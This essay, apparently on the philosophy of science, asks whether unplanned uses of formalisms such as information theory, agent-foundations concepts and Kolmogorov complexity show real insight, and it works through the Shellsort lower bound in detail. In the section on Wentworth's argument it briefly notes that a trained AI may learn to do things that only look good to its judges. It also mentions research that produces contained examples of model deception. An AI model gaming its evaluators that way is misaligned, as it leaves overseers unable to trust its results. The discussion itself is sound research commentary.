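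Pinder finds two relevant goals in the union's documents. One was clearly defined names, which either definition would have provided about equally well. The other was a classification that reflected current understanding of the solar system, and the definition with the extra condition served this goal better. The astronomer Steven Soter compared the mass of each body with the total mass of everything else in its neighbourhood. The ratio is over 5,000 for each of the eight planets, but only 0.07 for Pluto, 0.1 for Eris and 0.33 for the largest asteroid. The gap exists because the eight planets swept up or scattered the material around them, while the smaller bodies never finished doing so. Pinder concludes that the union chose the more fruitful definition.

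### Success at a goal that nobody had set

Suppose the 2006 definition had later helped to solve a problem that nobody in the union had in mind. By Pinder's standard, this would not make it more fruitful for the union's purposes in 2006. But Pinder allows that goals change and that the measure of fruitfulness changes with them, so the definition would count as fruitful for astronomers who took up the new problem. Other people normally plan the uses that a concept's makers did not, and they can judge the concept by their own goals, as biologists could when they adopted Nash equilibrium.

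Unplanned uses may still be special. Pinder is advising people who have to choose a definition, and they cannot aim at a goal they have not thought of. This advice does not address what a later success reveals about the definition. People also do not decide whether a concept meets the goals they set. The union could decide that it wanted a classification that reflected how planets form, but it could not create the gap between 0.33 and 5,000.

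Chris Haufe, whose 2024 book Schindler and Duerr review, defines fruitfulness in research as "the unexpected production of multiple families of solvable problems". He does not infer that a fruitful idea matches the world, because he thinks that whether an analogy between two problems is valid depends largely on agreement among the scientists who work on them. Schindler and Duerr object that he says almost nothing about how to get a theory that actually works. The objection is serious for unplanned uses, because biologists' agreement to treat a fight between stags as a game does not make the stags behave as the theorem requires.

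## The view that much apparent fruitfulness is fashion or selection

In the early 1950s psychologists, linguists, biologists and economists took up information theory more eagerly than the communications engineers for whom Shannon had written it. According to Kline's *What Is Information Theory a Theory Of?* (2004), the engineers were sceptical and did not apply the theory successfully until the late 1960s, in space and computer communications. Judging by its popularity in 1955, an observer would probably have expected the theory to be more useful in psychology than in space communications.

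Much of the enthusiasm had little to do with results. Shannon had deliberately left meaning out of his theory. But Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation, who wrote a popular introduction to it in 1949, suggested that it was also, to a significant degree, a theory of how messages convey meaning and affect conduct. In December 1953 *Fortune* magazine compared it to relativity and quantum theory. Soni and Goodman, in *TMI*, a chapter of their biography of Shannon, report that he had read a draft of the article and asked for a more modest opening, without success. They add that mentioning information theory was often a quick way to get research money. One paper of the time proposed using it to study birdsong, on the grounds that birds have to communicate in the presence of noise. (They do, but people knew this before 1948.)

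### Shannon's editorial

In December 1955, Louis de Rosa, chairman of the Professional Group on Information Theory at the Institute of Radio Engineers, asked his fellow information theorists how far their interests should extend (de Rosa, 1955, *In which fields do we graze?*). Some members wanted to take the theorems into psychology and biology, because the whole problem of communication runs from one brain to another, not just from one end of a wire to the other. Others wanted to keep to radio, electronics and wires, and to give up their ties even with television and computers. Narrowing the field that far would have been a mistake, since computer communications became one of the theory's first practical successes.

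Shannon replied three months later with a one-page editorial, *The Bandwagon* (1956). He admitted that the popularity of information theory was pleasant but thought it dangerous. The field was new and had connections with fashionable subjects such as automation, and its reputation had grown beyond its accomplishments. He feared that this "somewhat artificial prosperity" could collapse overnight once people noticed that a few exciting words, like "information" and "entropy", did not solve all their problems.

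His main argument was that the theory's basic results are "aimed in a very specific direction", which need not be relevant to psychology or economics. The editorial gives no example of this, but error correction provides one. Suppose an engineer has to send one of four letters down a line that sometimes turns a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. She could write the letters as 00, 01, 10 and 11 and send each pair three times, which takes six digits and lets the receiver correct any single error. Guizzo (2003), in *The Essential Message*, gives a code that does the same with five digits: 00000, 00111, 11100 and 11011. Any two of these differ in at least three places, so a single error still leaves the right one as the closest match. Shannon proved that every such line has a maximum rate, its capacity, and that below this rate suitable codes can make errors as rare as one likes. The theorem describes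 the best that someone free to choose the code can achieve, so it does not imply that a nerve or a stock market uses such a code.

Shannon therefore argued that anyone who wanted to apply the theory elsewhere should first thoroughly understand the mathematics and its use in communication. They should then form hypotheses about the new field and test them by experiment, a process he called slow and tedious and contrasted with "translating words to a new domain". For example, a person might act in some situations like an ideal decoder, a receiver that makes the best possible guess at a message from a damaged signal. Whether people do this is an experimental question, and Shannon wanted researchers to test it under a wide variety of conditions. He also told his own colleagues to do more research and less exposition, and to publish only their best work.

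Shannon also wrote in the editorial that he believed many of the theory's concepts would prove useful in these other fields, and that some results were already "quite promising". He expected the theory to have unplanned uses, but he denied that the number of people applying it showed that they had already found many.

Soni and Goodman point out that Shannon had every practical incentive to encourage the excitement, which makes his doubts more credible. Kline is less flattering and treats editorials like this one as "boundary work", by which members of a discipline settle what belongs to it and who may speak for it. Both accounts may be right, but Shannon's argument does not depend on his motives, because they do not affect whether a claim about human decoding has been tested.

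### Wiener, Elias and a borrower's defence

In June 1956 the same journal published an editorial by Norbert Wiener, *What is information theory?* Wiener's book *Cybernetics*, on control and communication in animals and machines, had done much to start the fashion. Kline cites the editorial as an example of Wiener using the term "information theory" more broadly than Shannon did. Shannon studied how to encode a message so that it survives noise, while Wiener studied how to filter noise out of a signal and predict what the signal will do next. The choice of definition affects what counts as an unplanned use. If information theory includes everything in *Cybernetics*, more successes in biology count as its own, but those successes are less surprising because animals were part of the subject from the start.

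In *Two Famous Papers* (1958), Peter Elias, an information theorist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took a view closer to Shannon's. He made fun of two kinds of paper that he said people kept writing. He called the first "Information Theory, Photosynthesis and Religion". Its author, an engineer or physicist, notices that psychology (or genetics, or business organization) can use words like "noise", "code" and "entropy", announces that the subject at last has a scientific basis, and leaves the details to the psychologists. Elias suggested that this author spend several years learning from a competent psychologist, and warned ironically that important unsolved problems might then distract him.

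The second paper is by a better mathematician. He starts with a radar problem that is interesting because it is nonlinear, and replaces it with an unrelated linear problem that he knows how to solve. After much difficult analysis, he shows that his answer agrees, in the few special cases that matter, with one that Wiener and others had obtained years before. The paper is a useful warning that real mathematics is not enough to distinguish a real application from a fashionable one, since its theorems are correct but the problem was changed to suit them.

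In 1957 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel accused the designers of document-search systems of rushing into fashionable subjects and making serious mistakes in logic. James Perry, one of the designers, replied that a "borrower takes nothing away from the lender", because the theorist can still use all his concepts. This is true of the theorems, but loose borrowing makes it harder to judge what the theory has achieved. If many papers mention entropy and only a few need it, the number of papers is weak evidence of the theory's fruitfulness.

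Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, says that most papers published on the subject through 1950 were irrelevant to Shannon's work. Guizzo quotes the information theorist David Slepian, who wrote in 1998 of attempts to apply the theory in other fields that "for the most part only mirages were seen". Pierce and Slepian had both been Shannon's colleagues at Bell Laboratories, so they were not neutral. Guizzo agrees that the theory had no major impact on those fields but thinks its concepts proved valuable in some of them.

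### Forgotten formalisms

Fashion can explain why people use a formalism that does not help them, and luck may explain some of the cases where it does help. Arguments from fruitfulness usually begin with famous formalisms, which are famous partly because people found new uses for them. Robert Lucky, a former director of research at Bell Laboratories, once looked through other journals from 1947 to compare them with Shannon's work. Guizzo quotes him as saying he found "a lot of forgettable hopping, chirping, and flying engineering things" that had since died out. Hardly anyone writes the history of such things, so there is little record of how often people tried them on new problems and failed.

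An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are 1,000 formalisms, none of which captures anything beyond the problem its makers designed it for. Researchers try each one on 10 outside problems, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of a lucky success, meaning that the definitions happen to suit the new problem for no reason that would carry over to another. The chance that a given formalism fails all ten times is

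0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904,

so its chance of at least one success is about 0.096. About 96 of the 1,000 formalisms will therefore have an unplanned use. A historian who hears only about those 96 can fill a book with true stories of unexpected success, and the book will give readers a completely wrong idea of what the formalisms have captured.

The best reply is that a formalism that succeeds by luck usually does not succeed again. In the example, only about 4 of the 1,000 formalisms succeed on two or more problems, and there is about one chance in nine that any of them succeeds on three. Researchers could also try each of the 96 successful formalisms on ten new problems. If the first successes were only luck, about 9 of the 96 will succeed again, so luck is a poor explanation if 50 do. The second round is a fair test because the researchers chose the 96 before they knew its results.

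This reply works less well for famous formalisms, because people try them more often. Suppose researchers try a fashionable but empty formalism on 200 problems. With the same 1% chance each time, it has a 32% chance of at least three lucky successes. An obscure formalism that does capture something, and has a 20% chance of success on each problem, has the same 32% chance of at least three successes if researchers try it on only ten problems. Three successes are impressive in ten attempts but not in 200, and a list of successes leaves out the number of attempts.

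Judging the list therefore requires knowing roughly how many attempts failed, and researchers seldom publish failures. One remedy is to choose a field first and then follow everyone in it who tried the formalism. Kline did something like this for library and information science, and found that most applications of Shannon's theory between 1948 and 1970 achieved little. A similar history of every field where researchers tried information theory would be more informative than any collection of its successes.

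The 1% is also disputable. It may be about right, or even too low, for a loose application where a dozen other formalisms would have worked as well. It seems much too high when a long series of definitions and theorems all have to hold in the new field, because a poor fit would show in so many places. One detailed use can therefore be better evidence than several loose ones.

### Mathematics that fits everything

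Some formalisms have new uses because they are flexible enough to describe almost anything, rather than through luck. A polynomial with ten adjustable coefficients can pass through any ten points on a graph, provided no two lie on the same vertical line. So a scientist who fits one exactly to ten measurements learns nothing from the fit about what produced them.

Shannon entropy is nearly as flexible. Its formula,

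H = −Σ p log₂ p,

needs only a list of probabilities, p, that add up to 1. A forest with eight equally common species of tree has an entropy of 3 bits, and so does a library whose loans are divided equally among eight subjects. Neither calculation could have failed, so neither is a discovery about forests or libraries. A careless user can stretch Nash equilibrium in the same way by inventing the payoffs. If every outcome is worth the same to every player, nobody can gain by changing strategy, and any behaviour whatever is an equilibrium.

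People who worked with information theory in the 1950s noticed the problem. Henry Quastler, a radiologist who tried to apply it to biology, found the theory "frustrating and elusive" because it seemed able to solve any problem but proved harder to apply than he had expected. Colin Cherry, an electrical engineer at Imperial College in London, complained about people who wrote of the "entropies" of social and economic systems in "method-starved studies". A use that was bound to be possible is equally likely whether or not the concept captures any structure. Its likelihood ratio in Bayes's theorem is therefore 1, so it should not change anyone's opinion of the concept.

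A defender could answer that arithmetic also applies to everything, and nobody thinks it shallow. But this doesn't show that new uses of a concept are evidence of insight, since a farmer who counts his sheep gives us no further reason to think that numbers are a deep idea.

A better answer is that a formalism can have a very general definition and still have theorems that rule things out. Suppose a source sends a stream of symbols, each chosen independently from a set of four with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per symbol. Encoding the four symbols as 0, 10, 110 and 111 takes 1.75 binary digits per symbol on average, and Shannon's theory implies that no code does better if the receiver is to recover every message exactly. If someone regularly manages with 1.6 digits per symbol, either the assumed probabilities are wrong or the symbols are not independent.

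The flexibility argument therefore counts against particular uses of a formalism, such as the entropy of the forest, and not against the formalism as a whole. Some applications of information theory in the 1950s were specific enough to fail. Shannon had imitated English with Markov processes, which choose each letter or word with probabilities that depend on the ones just before it. This suggested that such a process might adequately model language. In 1956 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued in an information theory journal that it could not, because English has grammatical patterns that no Markov process can produce.

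## What agent theorists and their critics infer

Shannon told people who wanted to borrow his theory to test it by experiment in their own field. In *Agent foundations*, Altair explains why he does not find such advice useful at present. Like a scientist, he wants to understand something in the world, but he works almost entirely by reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems. Unlike most mathematicians, he has not yet decided which mathematical objects to study. Chemists needed experiments because everyday experience fits many different theories of matter, but Altair thinks that someone who has lived among agents for decades already has the data and only needs to understand it.

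### The comparison with computability

Altair's model is computability theory, which studies what problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. He doubts that Archimedes could have discovered it, because nothing in Archimedes' life would have suggested the idea of a computing machine. But Altair thinks people in the time of Charles Babbage, who designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s, could have worked out the theory without knowing anything about transistors. He adds that researchers developed much of quantum computing theory before anyone had built a quantum computer.

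Altair also wrote that Alan Turing developed his theory of computation, published in 1936, so that people could build better computers. A commenter who had read Andrew Hodges's biography of Turing remembered it differently. Turing was trying to solve the *Entscheidungsproblem* ("decision problem"), a question in pure logic posed by David Hilbert. It asks whether some mechanical procedure can decide, for any statement, whether that statement follows from given axioms. Turing had to define "mechanical procedure" before he could prove that the answer is no, and his definition later suited people who designed and programmed computers. (Altair replied that he was not very confident of his own version.)

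The correction makes computability theory a better example of unplanned use than Altair realised, but a worse precedent for his project. The case shows that someone can find the right concept without experiments, but not that people can find one on purpose because an engineering problem requires it.

Logicians also had evidence for Turing's definition before computers existed. Alonzo Church had proposed a very different-looking definition, which used rules for rewriting formulas, and Turing proved that the two definitions cover exactly the same functions. When two people start from different ideas and arrive at the same category, it is less likely that either of them invented it. Agent theorists could look for this kind of evidence without running experiments.

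### Concepts that hold up under pressure

John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) makes a different argument for exact concepts. It starts from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. A factory rewarded for the number of nails it makes will produce tiny, useless nails. Similarly, a powerful AI system trained to do things that look good to human judges may learn to do things that only look good.

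A measure that was slightly wrong everywhere would do little harm. If it is never off by more than 1 point on a 100-point scale, the option it scores highest is at most 2 points worse than the best one available. Measures are dangerous when they are accurate in familiar cases but badly wrong in unfamiliar ones, because a strong optimiser will search out the unfamiliar cases.

Wentworth disagrees with the many people who conclude that every measure fails under enough pressure. He gives the example of an engineer who wants to stop electronic equipment from leaking secrets through stray radio signals. She might require the signal to have zero correlation with the secret. Suppose the secret, X, is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the signal, Y, is X². The averages of X and of XY are both 0, so the correlation is zero. But an eavesdropper who receives Y = 0 knows that X is 0.

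Her mistake was to use correlation when she needed mutual information, which is

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y),

where H is Shannon entropy and H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. In the example this is 1.585 + 0.918 − 1.585, or about 0.92 bits, so the signal gives away more than half of the secret's 1.585 bits. Mutual information is zero only if X and Y are independent. In that case nothing the eavesdropper calculates from Y, however ingenious, will improve his guess about X. Wentworth calls a definition that holds up in this way a "True Name", and he wants to find True Names for concepts such as goals and optimization.

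Holding up under pressure is not quite the same as being fruitful. Even if the eavesdropper uses statistics the engineer never thought of, the problem is still secrecy, which Shannon himself worked on during the Second World War. Wentworth connects the two by saying that True Names "show up all over the place", so researchers who study different examples of a concept should be able to extract the same definition from any of them. His "acid test" is to show that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept. This is close to Frege's idea that more follows from a good definition than its author put into it. Wentworth wants the demonstration to be empirical as well as mathematical, which is more than Altair can offer at present.

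Even the right concept protects only against the leaks that someone thinks to check. Suppose that the secret is a single bit and the equipment also generates a random bit. The radio signal reveals the random bit, and the power consumption reveals whether the two bits are equal. Neither measurement alone has any mutual information with the secret, but together they have one full bit, so anyone who takes both can work out the secret. The definition therefore covers this leak, but an engineer who had never thought about power consumption would not have calculated the mutual information for both measurements together.

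The example also shows only that some vague ideas have True Names. The critics focus on the separate question of whether "goal" has one.

### The case against

The most detailed criticism is an anonymous reply to Altair's essay on LessWrong. It begins with the selection problem, which affects pure mathematics as much as engineering, and then applies it to Altair's comparison of agency with computation. People managed to make the vague idea of computation exact, but there are other vague ideas, perhaps including consciousness, that nobody has made exact, and nobody knows whether it is possible. Anyone who compares agency with computation assumes that agency is one of the ideas that can be made exact.

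Mateusz Bagiński, a more sympathetic commenter, suggested that agency might turn out to be like the subjects of complex-systems research, where researchers can prove some results but discover much of the behaviour only by observation or simulation. He mentioned Kleiber's law, which says that an animal's energy use is proportional to its body mass raised to the power 3/4, so an animal 16 times as heavy uses about 8 times as much energy. Max Kleiber found the pattern in measurements in the 1930s. Decades later, Geoffrey West and his colleagues derived it from the geometry of the networks that carry supplies around the body, but they might never have looked for a derivation without the measurements.

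The same anonymous critic demanded that a theory of agency explain something about humans or current AI models. Altair's excuse that current models do not display powerful agency dates from August 2025, and it becomes weaker as AI systems do more on their own. The critic's better point uses Nate Soares's prediction that the first minds people build will be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal. If a theory of ideal agents does not apply to people because they are too messy, it may not apply to the minds it is supposed to make safe either.

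*Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) makes a constructive version of this complaint. It accepts that only a general theory is likely to carry over from present systems to much more capable ones, but argues that the history of science gives little hope of building such a theory from nothing. It proposes that researchers deliberately produce small, contained examples of deception and other feared behaviour in current models, measure them, and generalise from the results.

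Altair's own historical examples partly support this. He notes that nuclear physicists got the first reactors and bombs mostly right on the first try. But those physicists had spent years measuring how neutrons behave, and Enrico Fermi's team built a series of smaller test piles before the reactor it started in Chicago in December 1942.

### Forgotten experiments

A LessWrong user called aysja defended Altair in the discussion under *Agent foundations*, pointing out that most experiments are forgotten too, and nobody concludes that experiments are a bad method. Many basic concepts, including Einstein's account of simultaneity, Turing machines and information theory, came mainly from thinking. The value of the successes also matters, so a method that fails 99 times in 100 may still be worth using if the hundredth result is as good as Turing's.

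The critic answered that experiments are for discarding ideas. An experimenter can learn that an idea is wrong, whereas a theorist can go on proving correct theorems about the wrong concept indefinitely. The difference is real, but the critic exaggerates it, because mathematicians do abandon definitions that turn out to be contradictory, trivial or unproductive. Still, a coherent and interesting definition could avoid all these failures and have nothing to do with agents.

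Altair then conceded that by "experiments" he had meant things like running code, not every kind of contact with reality, and that he worries constantly about whether his assumptions are realistic. He also conceded that he does not yet have a theory to test and, after a little over three years of work, would not be surprised to need a few more. When another commenter, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory, which physicists have been unable to test, Altair replied that he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. These replies bring him much closer to his critics than the essay did, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about how much time he should get to develop such a theory.

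Showell asked to see such a prediction. Cole Wyeth, who works on related theory, offered one of his own: that language models would be reasonably good, without special training, at predicting the output of randomly chosen programs. An experiment apparently bore this out, but Wyeth described the connection with agent foundations as very loose. (The discussion changed at least one reader's idea of who was on which side. The critic had quoted Richard Ngo against reasoning about intelligence by analogy with physics, and Ngo joined in to say that he had since changed his mind.)

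In September 2026, LessWrong's topic page, also called *Agent foundations*, still described a divided field. Some people think that AI alignment requires clearing up these confusions, and others prefer more practical approaches. An essay posted on the forum that June attacked the popular compromise that the field "needs more empirical grounding". Its author argued that either agent foundations can succeed without experiments or there is no such field, and that no other position makes sense. People on both sides can agree that experiments would improve some of the weaker work, but they mean incompatible things by it. The warning about false agreement is useful, but there are other coherent positions, such as Altair's view in the comments that the theory must come first and the tests later.

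### What follows for unplanned uses

Few of these writers discuss unplanned uses directly, but their arguments bear on several claims about them that are easy to confuse.

One inference is that good agent theory should have unplanned uses. Wentworth's view implies this, since a concept that shows up everywhere should help people in other fields. The view in *My take on agent foundations*, by the LessWrong user zhukeepa (2018), implies it too. Zhukeepa thinks it is a misconception that the researchers intend to build an AI with one component for each of their formalisms. On this view the benefit is conceptual clarity, and clarity about goals or good reasoning ought to help an economist or a biologist too. The claim is less convincing for concepts made for situations that few natural agents face, such as that of a program that can read its own code.

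Someone can expect the theory to find unplanned uses eventually and still deny that their absence counts much against it today, if few outsiders have tried the formalisms. Altair's own work provides even less evidence either way, because he has not yet formulated a theory that others could apply. The absence matters more for formalisms that have been in print for years, and it would matter a great deal if many competent outsiders had tried them and given up.

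Unplanned use is indirect evidence of insight, and it matters more when a direct test would come too late to be useful. Altair says his whole purpose is to reduce the risk from advanced AI, and he thinks building a powerful agent just to learn from it would be too dangerous. Some defenders would say that unplanned use is the wrong test for work with one urgent aim, as it would be for a parachute. But people can test a parachute with a dummy before anyone jumps, so they don't need indirect evidence that it works.

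A commenter on *My take on agent foundations* compared AI developers to people who want to build a space rocket before anyone has invented calculus or orbital mechanics. The comparison is meant to show why basic research is necessary, but it also shows why a concept's uses beyond its original purpose matter. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus for purposes other than rocketry, and two centuries of success with other problems gave Konstantin Tsiolkovsky good reason to trust it when he used it to derive his rocket equation, published in 1903.

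The defenders are right that unplanned use makes a bad target, which is another instance of Goodhart's law. If funders paid agent theorists for outside applications, the theorists would choose topics that produced them and stretch their definitions to fit. The applications would then be planned, and would be weak evidence of insight in the concepts.

### Where the views part

Philosophers of science, information theorists and agent theorists disagree about much the same five questions:

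- Does the formal content do the work? The people who apply a formalism in a new field may have supplied the important ideas themselves.
- Can false theories be as fruitful as true ones? McMullin's argument for realism requires that they usually cannot, while an instrumentalist has no reason to be surprised if they can.
- Can anyone tell shared structure from borrowed words? Shannon thought that careful researchers could, but Elias's joke about the radar problem suggests that knowing the mathematics is not enough.
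- How long should people wait? Altair asks for a few more years before he has a theory at all, whereas Showell already counts the shortage of testable predictions against the field.
- Is outside uptake enough? Haufe leaves the validity of an analogy largely to the agreement of the scientists who use it, but Shannon did not think that his theory's popularity in other fields showed that it worked there.

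## Kolmogorov complexity as a proof method

It is easier to tell whether the formal content is responsible for the results with Kolmogorov complexity than with most formalisms, because mathematicians have several times removed the concept from a finished proof, which shows what it contributed.

### What the three inventors wanted

Three people reached the definition independently in the 1960s, and each had a different use for it. Solomonoff wanted it for prediction. In one of the models in his *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, published in 1964, a sequence has a higher prior probability if short inputs make a universal computer print it. (Theorists of ideal agents still use this prior.)

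In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, the English translation of his 1965 paper, Kolmogorov (1968) explained why Shannon's entropy was a poor measure of the information in a single object. He thought entropy suited a flow of congratulatory telegrams, which are numerous and similar. But he saw little sense in asking for the entropy of *War and Peace*, because nobody can say which "possible novels" it belongs with or how probable each is. He had the same difficulty with the hereditary information needed to reproduce a cockroach. He also hoped to put probability theory on a new basis by calling a member of a large set "random" if it has no short description.

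In *On the Length of Programs for Computing Finite Binary Sequences* (1966), Gregory Chaitin started from a programmer's question about the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of 0s and 1s. He proposed that a string is patternless if no string of the same length needs a much longer program.

None of them was trying to find out how long it takes to sort a list, although their work was close to that subject. Chaitin was studying computing machines, and Kolmogorov regretted that his measure ignores how long a short program may have to run, and planned to study running time later. But the problems they stated and solved in their papers concern descriptions, so the use of the concept to analyse algorithms was unplanned.

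### Most strings have no short description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written C(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. Changing the programming language changes C(x) by at most a constant, because a program written in one language will run in another if it comes with an interpreter, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on x. A string of a million digits that repeats 01 has a very low complexity, since a short program can print 01 half a million times. The conditional version, C(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input.

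A counting argument shows that such strings are rare. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. The number of programs shorter than n bits is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1,

and each prints at most one string, so at least one string of n bits has no program shorter than itself. Such a string is incompressible. In the same way there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than n − c bits, so fewer than one string in 2ᶜ can be shortened by more than c bits. Fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten.

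Nobody can produce a long incompressible string and prove that it is one. If a program could search through the strings of n bits and stop at the first incompressible one, that program and the number n would together be a short description of the string. The proofs that follow need only the fact that such strings exist and are common.

A proof by the incompressibility method, which dates from about 1980, starts with an incompressible object of the kind the theorem is about, such as a list in an order with no pattern. The prover supposes that the theorem is false for this object and uses that supposition to describe the object more briefly than its incompressibility allows, which is a contradiction. Because nearly all objects of that kind are nearly incompressible, the theorem holds for nearly all of them, and usually on average.

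*Some Examples of Average-case Analysis by the Incompressibility Method*, by Jiang, Li and Vitanyi, begins with a well-known result. Suppose a program sorts n keys by comparing two at a time. If we record which key was larger in each comparison, using one bit each time, we can recover the original order from the record. There are n! possible orders, so an order with no short description takes about log n! bits to describe (all logarithms here are to base 2), and the program must make at least that many comparisons to sort it. For 1,000 keys, this is about 8,530 comparisons.

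### The Shellsort bound

Donald Shell published Shellsort in 1959. It improves on insertion sort, which moves each key in turn left past the larger keys until it meets a smaller one. Insertion sort is slow because keys move one place at a time. Shellsort makes p passes with shrinking gaps h₁, h₂, ..., hₚ, ending with 1. Pass k divides the list into hₖ sublists, each made up of keys hₖ places apart, and sorts each sublist by insertion, so every step moves a key hₖ places.

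Shellsort with gaps 2 and 1 sorts the list 4 3 2 1 in two passes. In the first pass, the sublists are 4, 2 and 3, 1. Key 2 moves one step past 4, key 1 moves one step past 3, and the list becomes 2 1 4 3. In the second pass, key 1 moves past 2 and key 3 moves past 4. This takes four steps in total, while plain insertion sort needs six.

*Average-Case Complexity of Shellsort* (Jiang, Li and Vitányi, 1999) used the incompressibility method to prove the first useful lower bound on the average number of steps Shellsort takes for an arbitrary number of passes, assuming every initial order is equally likely. Donald Knuth had already found the average for two passes, about n^(5/3) with the best gaps, and Andrew Yao had derived a complicated expression for three.

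They describe the initial order with np numbers, which give how many steps each of the n keys moves left in each of the p passes. In the example, keys 1, 2, 3 and 4 move 1, 1, 0 and 0 steps in the first pass, and 1, 0, 1 and 0 in the second.

These numbers determine the initial order, because one can use them to run the sort backwards. The distance a key moves equals the number of larger keys to its left in its sublist when the pass begins. To undo the second pass in the example, one starts with 4 and inserts the other keys in decreasing order. Key 3 had one larger key to its left, which gives 4 3. Key 2 had none, which gives 2 4 3, and key 1 had one, which gives 2 1 4 3. The same procedure on the two sublists then undoes the first pass and returns 4 3 2 1.

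Let M be the total number of steps. The number of ways to split M into np whole numbers, with zeros allowed, is the binomial coefficient

D(M) = (M + np − 1 choose np − 1).

Anyone who knows n, the gaps and M can therefore pick out the right sequence of distances with log D(M) further bits. Stating M takes only a few times log n bits, because M is at most pn². If the initial order is nearly incompressible, it follows that

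log D(M) ≥ log n! − (a few times log n).

All that remains is to see how large M must be. Two standard estimates are that D(M) is at most [e(M/np + 1)]ⁿᵖ and that n! is at least (n/e)ⁿ, where e is about 2.718. If we put these into the inequality and take the np-th root of both sides, the leftover terms in log n stop mattering as n grows, and we get, very nearly,

M ≥ np × [(n/e)^(1/p)/e − 1].

When p is small compared with log n, the −1 becomes negligible and M grows at least as fast as p × n^(1 + 1/p). At least a fraction 1 − 1/n of all orders are incompressible enough for the argument, so the bound also holds for the average.

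For one pass, the lower bound is n², which is right for insertion sort. For two passes it is n^(3/2), which is valid but weaker than Knuth's n^(5/3). The bound also implies that any sequence of gaps that sorts in about n log n steps on average must use a number of passes proportional to log n, because fewer passes move the keys too often and more passes make too many comparisons. It is not known whether such a sequence exists.

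The 1999 paper claims the bound on movements for every p up to log n, but when p equals log n, n^(1/p) is 2, the bracket is negative and the argument gives no bound on movements. *Analysis of Sorting Algorithms by Kolmogorov Complexity (A Survey)* (Vitányi, 2018) claims the bound only when p is small compared with log n. For larger p, it relies on the fact that every pass makes about n comparisons anyway.

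Vitányi (2015), in *On the Average-Case Complexity of Shellsort*, also gives a sharper bound that depends on the gaps: n times the sum of the ratios n/h₁, h₁/h₂ and so on. For two passes with h₁ = n^(1/3), it agrees with Knuth's n^(5/3). But the printed proof treats a term of size 2 log log n as negligible compared with the constant 3, which could weaken the bound by a factor of about (log n)², so for now the bound is better treated as a claim than as a theorem.

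### Other problems the method solved

The lecture slides *The Incompressibility Method using Kolmogorov Complexity* list further results and how long each problem had been open. In the table, a Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes on a tape.

| Result | Years open |
|---|---|
| Average-case lower bound for Shellsort | 40 |
| Average-case analysis of Heapsort, another sorting method | 30 |
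| A Turing machine with one work tape may need about n² steps to imitate n steps of a machine with two | 20 |
| k work tapes are better than k − 1 | 20 |
| A machine with a fixed number of one-way reading heads, and no other storage that grows, cannot search a text for a given string | 13 |

The people who developed the method drew up this list, so it leaves out the problems on which the method failed. The years are also approximate. The slides give Heapsort 30 years in one place and 40 in another, and they mention an analysis by Russel Schaffer and Robert Sedgewick as well as the incompressibility proof, which Ian Munro suggested. Researchers had also made progress on the question about one and two tapes during the twenty years it was open. Wolfgang Paul proved a weaker bound in 1982, Pavol Ďuriš and Zvi Galil improved it in 1983, and Wolfgang Maass, Li and Vitányi settled the question in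 1985.

An earlier proof by Paul shows how the method works on machines. Suppose a single-tape machine has to check that the two halves of its input are the same, and its input is 0ⁿx0ⁿx, where x is an incompressible string of n bits. For any boundary between two cells in the second block of zeros, a record of the machine's internal state at each crossing is enough to recover x. One tries every string y in place of the second x, and only the right one can produce the same record and end in acceptance, since otherwise the machine would also accept 0ⁿx0ⁿy, whose halves differ. The record must therefore contain about n bits, so the number of crossings is proportional to n. There are about n such boundaries, so the computation takes at least some constant times n² steps.

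Sometimes the method gives weaker bounds than the alternatives. One example is the longest sequence of bits that appears in the same order, though not necessarily in adjacent places, in two random strings of n bits. Jiang and colleagues prove that its average length is between about 0.667n and 0.867n. Other people had already narrowed this to between 0.762n and 0.838n, but their arguments are more intricate and much longer than the incompressibility proofs.

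### Taking the concept out again

A sceptic can object that all these proofs are really counting arguments. The Shellsort proof is easy to convert into one. Every initial order produces a different sequence of np distances. If M is chosen so that fewer than n!/n sequences have a total of M or less, then fewer than one order in n can finish within M steps, and the same estimates give the same bound. This version needs no universal computer, no shortest program, and no bits to encode M.

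Vitányi prints the original Shellsort proof in his survey and says that it was later found to translate into a counting argument, which the 2000 journal version uses. He also concedes more generally that any true result with a proof can be proved from the ordinary axioms of mathematics. For him, the question is whether a method "facilitates and guides the proving effort", and he finds it instructive that thinking about code lengths led to the advance on Shellsort.

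By Frege's test, Kolmogorov complexity contributes nothing to the Shellsort theorem, because the proof can be completed without it. That seems too harsh a judgment of its fruitfulness, since counting was available to everyone from 1959 and nobody found the proof. But the concept may not have made the difference. Knuth and Yao wanted exact answers for two and three passes, which is a harder problem than finding a rough bound for any number of passes p, and perhaps few good people had looked for the rough bound.

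The concept has a clearer advantage when a proof needs many properties at once. Jiang and colleagues give an example about multiplying two n × n tables of 0s and 1s by a method that repeatedly scans part of a column for the first 1. They need to show that no scan takes long. If a scan met 4 log n zeros in a row, a description of the tables could replace those zeros with their location, which takes only a little over 2 log n bits, so the tables would be compressible. Similar arguments show that about half the scans stop at the first entry, a quarter at the second, and so on. A probabilistic proof would bound the chance of each kind of failure and add up the bounds, whereas an incompressible table has all these properties together because no program can shorten it by much.

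The universal computer in Kolmogorov's definition makes this possible. The Shellsort proof needs only one way of encoding an order, which can be fixed in advance, so universality is a convenience there. Universality matters more when a proof has to exclude every pattern without listing them. Kolmogorov considered it a disadvantage that his measure ignores how long a program runs, but this is harmless in a proof, because the description only has to determine the object, however long decoding takes.

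### Moser's compression argument

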